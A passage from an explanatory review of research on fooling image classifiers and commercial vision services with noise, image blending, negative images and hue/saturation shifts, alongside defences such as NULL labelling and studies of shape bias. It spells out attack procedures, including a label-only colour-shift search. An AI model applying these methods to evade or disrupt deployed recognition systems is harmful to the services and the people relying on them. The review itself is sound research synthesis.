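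The low densities make the result look worse than the one from 2017, but the two studies do not show whether the service had become better or worse, because Goodman and Wei used a stricter test. They counted any top label other than "cat" as a failure, presumably including a correct but broader label such as "Mammal", whereas Hosseini and colleagues had required completely different labels.

Goodman and Wei could not add defences to the commercial services, so they trained their own classifier on four kinds of animal. By varying the training images and filtering the inputs, they raised its accuracy under impulse noise from 50% to 95%. The same defences helped much less when they blended each picture with a second, highly detailed image, raising accuracy from 25% to 40%. Blending also fooled Google's service 98% of the time. An attacker who found that a service filtered out noise could switch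 to blending, although at the strongest settings the original made up only 10 to 20% of the blended picture.

In *Countering Inconsistent Labelling by Google's Vision API for Rotated Images*, Apte, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues (2019) wrote that Cloud Vision had become more robust over the previous few years, but gave no measurements to support this. They tested rotation by turning 100 street photographs in steps of three degrees, and found that large rotations removed most of the high-confidence labels. Some of the replacement labels were correct but less specific, such as "Architecture" for "Landmark".

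The best evidence of improvement comes from face detection. In May 2021, Dooley, Goldstein and Dickerson (2021), in *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection*, sent more than five million images to Google, Amazon and Microsoft. They applied the 15 corruptions from ImageNet-C and counted an error whenever the number of detected faces changed. Google handled noise better than Amazon and Microsoft, although Microsoft did better than Google across all the corruptions. Dooley and colleagues suggest that Google may have been filtering out noise before analysing the images.

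That is the remedy Hosseini's group had recommended four years earlier, but the explanation is a guess, and a better-trained model could have had the same effect. Corrupted images still produced an average error of at least 7% for every service and dataset, compared with well under 1% for clean images. In one dataset, the average error across the three services was higher for people in dim light (12.5%) than for those in bright light (7.8%).

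The software engineers Cummaudo, Vasa and colleagues cite the 2017 result in *Requirements of API Documentation* (2020) as evidence that developers need to understand the limits of vision services before building on them. They report that labelling fails with "as little as 10% noise", which is true of some images, but the Washington group needed more than that on average.

### Noise and current vision models

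Newer models tolerate noise much better. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested 11 openly available vision-language models, which give text answers to questions about images. They altered the images in 49 ways, most of them at three strengths, and included impulse noise. On one test of visual understanding, the models answered 85 to 91% of the questions correctly with clean images, and even severe noise often had little effect. But strong shot noise, which imitates the random arrival of light at a camera sensor, lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemma model by 12.9 percentage points, compared with about 5 for the Qwen models.

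These figures are not directly comparable with those from 2017. The models chose from a list of answers, which is easier than producing labels without one, and a model can sometimes guess the answer from the question alone. Corruption can also do damage that accuracy doesn't measure. In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models under 19 kinds of corruption and found that mild corruption could raise accuracy while making the models' confidence less reliable. Some of the gains came from unstable switches from wrong answers to right ones. Sui and colleagues selected images whose answers changed under corruption, so such switches are probably rarer in ordinary use.

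In tests by Saxena and colleagues, spatial changes to an image did more harm than noise. A mild "glass blur", which shuffles nearby pixels, caused an average loss of 8.1 points, and flipping a picture upside down caused a loss of 10.3. The largest losses, of up to 34 points, came from resampling and from stretching parts of the image. The researchers suspect that this is because most of these models divide an image into small patches, and such changes disrupt the patterns within each patch. Services often resize images before analysing them, so such damage could occur without an attacker.

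## A defence and the study of shape and colour, 2017 and 2018

In March 2017 Hosseini's group also proposed a defence that, unlike the noise filter and random frame sampling, would change the classifier itself so that it could refuse an input. Over the next year they studied why image classifiers fail on pictures that people recognise easily.

### A label for invalid inputs

An ordinary classifier has to divide its confidence among a fixed set of classes, even when the input looks like nothing in its training data. NULL labelling adds a NULL class for inputs the classifier should reject. Hosseini and colleagues designed it to block transferability, so that an adversarial example made against an attacker's substitute model would be classified as NULL rather than as the wrong digit or road sign.

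The hard part is deciding how much alteration justifies a rejection. Ordinary test images differ slightly from the training images, so a classifier trained to reject every altered image would do badly on clean ones too. The group therefore made the probability of NULL grow with the share of pixels changed. Training has three steps:

1. Train the classifier briefly on clean images. Its parameters start at random values, and adversarial examples made against a random classifier would not resemble those that threaten the finished one.
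2. Set the NULL probability for each size of change. The trainer attacks a held-out set of images, changing one pixel at a time until the classifier makes a mistake. If 60% of the successful attacks needed less than a certain share of the pixels, any image with that share changed gets a NULL probability of 0.6.
3. Train on both kinds of input. Half the time the classifier receives a clean image, and half the time a new adversarial example made against its current parameters.

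For each image, the classifier learns to match a list of target probabilities. Suppose there are *K* ordinary classes, *p* is the NULL probability, and *q* is the confidence the classifier should have in the right answer for a clean image. The targets are:

- *q*(1 − *p*) for the true class
- *p* for NULL
- (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)/(*K* − 1) for each other class.

Handwritten digits have 10 classes, and the group set *q* to 0.9. If an altered digit has a NULL probability of 0.6, the true class gets 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, NULL gets 0.6, and each of the nine wrong digits gets 0.1 × 0.4 / 9, or about 0.004. NULL has the highest probability, so the classifier should reject the image. If a smaller change gives a NULL probability of 0.3, the true class gets 0.63 and the classifier should still output the correct digit.

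In the group's tests, no adversarial example transferred to the digit classifier. On German traffic signs, the transfer rate was near zero for attacks that changed a few pixels and under 10% for attacks that changed many pixels slightly. The remaining failures came from moderate changes, which were large enough to mislead the classifier but too small to trigger a rejection. Attackers who could query the classifier gained little, because it labelled most of their altered images NULL, which revealed little about the boundaries between its real classes.

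The defence barely changed the network's accuracy on clean images, which was 99.35% for digits without the defence and 99.46% with it, and 97.77% for traffic signs without it and 97.37% with it. Rejected clean images presumably count as errors, so the defence could have wrongly rejected at most about 0.5% of the digits and 2.6% of the signs.

Hosseini and colleagues argue that rejecting a suspicious input is often safer than guessing its original label, because the system can pass the input to a person. In medicine, a rejection might mean another test, which is less serious than a wrong diagnosis. A self-driving car could ask the driver to take over. Existing systems already sent cases to people when the classifier's confidence was low, but adversarial examples can produce high confidence in a wrong answer.

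This argument is weaker where decisions are urgent or numerous. A driver may not be ready to take over at once, and someone who only wants to disrupt a service could flood it with inputs that need human review.

### Attackers who know about the extra class

The group tested NULL labelling only against attackers who did not have the classifier's parameters. That suited their aim of protecting cloud services, but such protection fails if the parameters leak. They noted that an attacker could fool both a classifier and another team's detector at once, but did not test whether the same was true of their own method.

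Two months later, Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, broke ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. The ten did not include NULL labelling, but they included a very similar method by Kathrin Grosse and colleagues, which also adds a class for adversarial examples. Unlike NULL labelling, it assigns every altered image fully to that class and generates the altered images once, before retraining.

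Grosse's method caught 98.5% of adversarial examples on handwritten digits when the attacker did not know about it. When the attacker had the parameters and targeted the defended classifier, every attack succeeded, with an average change to the image only about 10% larger than for an undefended classifier.

Carlini and Wagner's result for an attacker who lacks the model's parameters is more relevant to NULL labelling. They split the training images in half and trained a defended classifier on each half. They then attacked one classifier and submitted the resulting images to the other. The attack succeeded 98% of the time, the same rate as without the defence.

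Hosseini's group had reported a transfer rate of zero for digits in a similar situation, but against a much weaker attacker with only 150 labelled digits. Carlini and Wagner's attacker had tens of thousands of images and a better method of calculating the changes. Carlini and Wagner found that Grosse's method detected almost all examples made with older methods, including the fast gradient sign method, which Hosseini's group had used in its tests. A zero transfer rate against those older attacks is therefore weak evidence that a defence would stop a well-equipped attacker. NULL labelling might have resisted longer than Grosse's method because it keeps generating new adversarial examples during training, but this would need testing.

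Hosseini later reached a similar conclusion about another kind of detector. In *Are Odds Really Odd?*, Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019) defeated a published test for unusual changes in a classifier's outputs when noise is added, and found that repeatedly retraining a detector against their attack did not help. In their other 2019 paper on robustness, *Dropping Pixels for Adversarial Robustness*, they returned to random sampling and found that a classifier given only a random selection of pixels is harder to attack but somewhat less accurate.

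### Traffic signs in reversed brightness

Adversarial training and NULL labelling both prepare a classifier for small changes. Turning an image into its negative changes almost every pixel, often by a large amount, but keeps the outlines. On a scale from 0 to 1, each colour value *x* becomes 1 − *x*, so black becomes white and red becomes cyan.

*On the Limitation of Convolutional Neural Networks in Recognizing Negative Images* (Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues, 2017) is a longer version of their March 2017 study. They trained networks on normal images and tested them on negatives. They also asked ten people to sort traffic signs into the 43 classes the network used.

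| Images | Classifier | Normal | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour traffic signs | Network | 98.54% | 12.66% |
| Colour traffic signs | Ten people | 98.48% | 97.31% |
| Grey traffic signs | Network | 98.12% | 12.29% |
| Grey traffic signs | Ten people | 98.00% | 96.41% |
| Handwritten digits | Network | 99.21% | 34.65% |
| Small colour photographs | Deepest network tested | 84.01% | 47.88% |

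Random guessing would have got 3.76% of the traffic signs right, so the network retained only a little of its ability. The participants did not know that the set included negatives, but they had a chart with an example of every sign, which let them work by elimination. For example, only one German sign is an octagon, so an octagon in any colour must be a stop sign. The chart gave people some advantage, as did a lifetime of seeing oddly coloured pictures, while the network had not been trained on any. But a gap of about 85 percentage points is too large for the chart alone to explain.

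Hosseini and colleagues attribute the differences between datasets mainly to the variety of the training images. The small photographs came from CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten classes, including birds, cats and trucks. Birds come in many colours, so a network trained on them may learn to ignore colour. Signs of one type look alike, so a network can classify them well by colours that disappear in the negative.

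When the group added shifted and mirrored copies of the digits to the training data, accuracy on normal digits stayed at about 99%, but accuracy on negatives fell from 34.65% to 12.38%. They repeated the experiment several times with similar results. The copies had the same light strokes on a dark background as the originals, so they did not train the network to ignore brightness.

Training on negatives improved the results on negatives, but Hosseini and colleagues object that developers cannot anticipate every change a system will encounter. They introduced the term "semantic adversarial example" for an image whose pixels may differ greatly from the original's but in which a person still sees the same object. Anyone can make a negative without access to the target model, so this attack is even simpler than adding noise to an image until Cloud Vision fails.

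### Three networks with the same test score

Children who learn a new word for an object tend to apply it to other objects of the same shape, whatever their colour. Psychologists call this shape bias. The results on negatives suggested that convolutional networks lack it, but a year later the group found that whether a network has it depends on its training.

Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Shape Bias Property of Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained three networks of the same design on handwritten digits. All three scored 99.5% on normal test digits, but their scores on negatives could hardly have differed more:

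- The network trained only on normal digits scored 28.3%.
- The network trained on normal digits and correctly labelled negatives scored 99.5%.
- The network trained on normal digits and deliberately mislabelled negatives, with each labelled as the next digit up, scored 0%.

The 0% was by design, because the group had trained that network to label a negative image of a 3 as a 4. The result still supports their main point that a high score on ordinary test images does not show whether a network relies on shape. This network could not have relied on shape alone, because the same shape had two different labels depending on its brightness.

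The group then tested whether a network could apply what it had learned about negatives to another digit. They trained it on normal images of all ten digits and negatives of nine, then tested it on negatives of the tenth. The network got 97.7% right with batch normalisation and none right without it. Batch normalisation is a common training technique that rescales the inputs to each layer so that their average and spread stay the same from one small batch of training images to the next.

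A plausible explanation for the 0% score is that every dark-on-light digit in the training data belonged to one of the nine other classes, so a network could fit the data perfectly by never assigning such an image to the tenth. Batch normalisation seems to have helped the network avoid this shortcut, but it was not sufficient by itself, since simpler networks without convolutional filters still scored 0% when they used it.

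The 97.7% figure is slightly inflated because the test used negatives of training images, which the network had already seen in their normal form. The same procedure gave 75.8% on CIFAR-10 with batch normalisation and 15.6% without it.

Training on unrelated images also helped. When Hosseini and colleagues added printed letters and their negatives to the normal digits, accuracy on negative digits rose from 29.1% to 99.8%. A network trained first on the letters and then only on normal digits reached 95.4%, so the later training did not erase what it had learned. With only 10 to 100 negative letters, however, accuracy on negative digits fell to 0%, and the network needed about 10,000 to reach 99%.

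### Shape against colour and texture

These results seem to conflict with *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), by Ritter, Barrett and colleagues at DeepMind. They used a test that psychologists give children. They showed a network a picture of an object and two others, one with the same shape and one with the same colour, and recorded which it treated as more similar to the first. A network trained on ImageNet chose the shape match 68% of the time on pictures from a psychology laboratory and 97% on pictures from the web.

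Much of the conflict comes from differences in what each team tested. Ritter and colleagues found a preference for shape in networks trained on a large and varied set of photographs. Hosseini's group, working mostly with small networks and uniform images, showed that convolutional networks do not have this preference by design. Ritter's team also found that networks of identical design varied greatly in shape bias depending on their random starting values, even though they classified almost equally well. That agrees with the Hosseini group's finding that the usual test score does not show whether a network has a shape bias.

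The two tests also measure different things. A network could rely more on shape than on colour and still fail on negatives, if its filters respond to a light stroke on a dark background but not to the reverse. Accuracy on negatives is easy to measure on thousands of images, but it depends on both shape bias and tolerance of reversed contrast.

Later work compared shape with texture instead of colour. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Robert Geirhos and colleagues made images in which shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Of the answers that matched either one, about 96% of people's matched the shape, compared with 22% of ResNet-50's. Training ResNet-50 on images with randomised textures raised its share to 81%, which supports the Washington group's view that shape bias depends on the training data.

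Alexa Tartaglini, Wai Keen Vong and Brenden Lake disputed the comparison with children in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022). Geirhos's team had tested networks on naming familiar objects, whereas psychologists usually ask children to match one object to another. When Tartaglini and her co-authors made the images and procedure more like the children's tests, the networks relied more on shape than on texture.

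A network can favour shape when it matches pictures and texture when it labels them. The labelling result matters more for a service such as Cloud Vision, which labels pictures. Neither result guarantees that a network will recognise a familiar shape in unfamiliar colours, which the Washington group tested next.

### Searching for a colour that fools the model

An attack that uses negatives produces unnatural-looking images, and each image has only one negative, so if it fails, the attacker has nothing else to try. In *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, Hosseini and Poovendran (2018) instead used colour shifts, which can produce many versions of the same picture.

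They described each pixel by its hue, saturation and value. Hue is the position on the colour wheel, saturation is how vivid the colour is, and value is the largest of the red, green and blue components, a rough measure of brightness. All three run from 0 to 1. The attack adds one number, δ_H, to the hue of every pixel and another, δ_S, to the saturation of every pixel:

- new hue = (hue + δ_H) mod 1, so that a colour pushed past the end of the wheel comes round to the start
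- new saturation = saturation + δ_S, cut off at 0 and 1
- new value = value.

Because every pixel shifts by the same amount, the picture does not become speckled. The attacker picks the hue and saturation shifts at random and submits the result, for up to 1,000 tries, needing only the label the model returns. The first try changes only the hue, and the permitted change in saturation grows with each failure, so the search favours pictures with natural saturation.

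On CIFAR-10 photographs, the accuracy of VGG16, a widely used convolutional network, fell from 93.6% to 5.7%. The lower figure is the share of images it still classified correctly after up to 1,000 attempts to fool it by recolouring. A single random hue shift fooled it on just over 14% of images, which is a better guide to what would happen if a camera or editing program accidentally distorted the colours.

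Hosseini and Poovendran also attacked a network by Aleksander Madry and colleagues, then the leading defence against small changes. Madry's team had trained it on images altered in the most damaging way they could find within a fixed limit for each pixel. The attack reduced its accuracy from 87.3% to 8.4%. A colour shift can go far beyond that limit, so the result did not contradict the claims made for the network, but it showed how little the protection extended to other kinds of change.

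Training VGG16 on randomly shifted images raised its accuracy under attack to 69.1% but lowered its accuracy on normal images to 89.9%. Hosseini and Poovendran expected the network to remain vulnerable to other semantic changes. They had found the same limitation with negative images, since a network becomes robust only to the changes it trains on.

### People's view of the recoloured pictures

The 2018 paper relied on its authors' own judgement that the objects stayed recognisable and the pictures looked natural. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) tested whether other people found such pictures natural. They applied the attack to larger photographs from ImageNet and recruited people online, excluding those who failed checks for colour blindness, comprehension or attention. The remaining 74 participants each rated 50 real and 50 altered photographs on a scale from −2 ("definitely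 modified") to +2 ("definitely real").

Real photographs had an average rating of +0.921 and altered ones −1.063, so people usually noticed the change. The participants knew that some pictures were altered and had practised spotting them, so casual viewers would probably notice less. Only one of the five newer, more complex attacks in the study produced altered pictures with a higher average rating than the colour shift did.

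The attack was also much less effective than in 2018, when it fooled Madry's network on most images. It succeeded on 14.2% of photographs against a version of ResNet-50 trained to resist small changes. Fazlija and colleagues made the attack harder by selecting photographs that their network classified correctly with high confidence. Larger photographs also contain more detail that a change of colour leaves intact.

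The participants judged whether a picture looked altered and were not asked to name the object in it. The definition of a semantic adversarial example requires only that people still recognise the object, and a person can recognise a lizard even when its colour is obviously odd. The ratings therefore count against the claim that the pictures look natural, but they do not test whether people can still tell what the pictures show.
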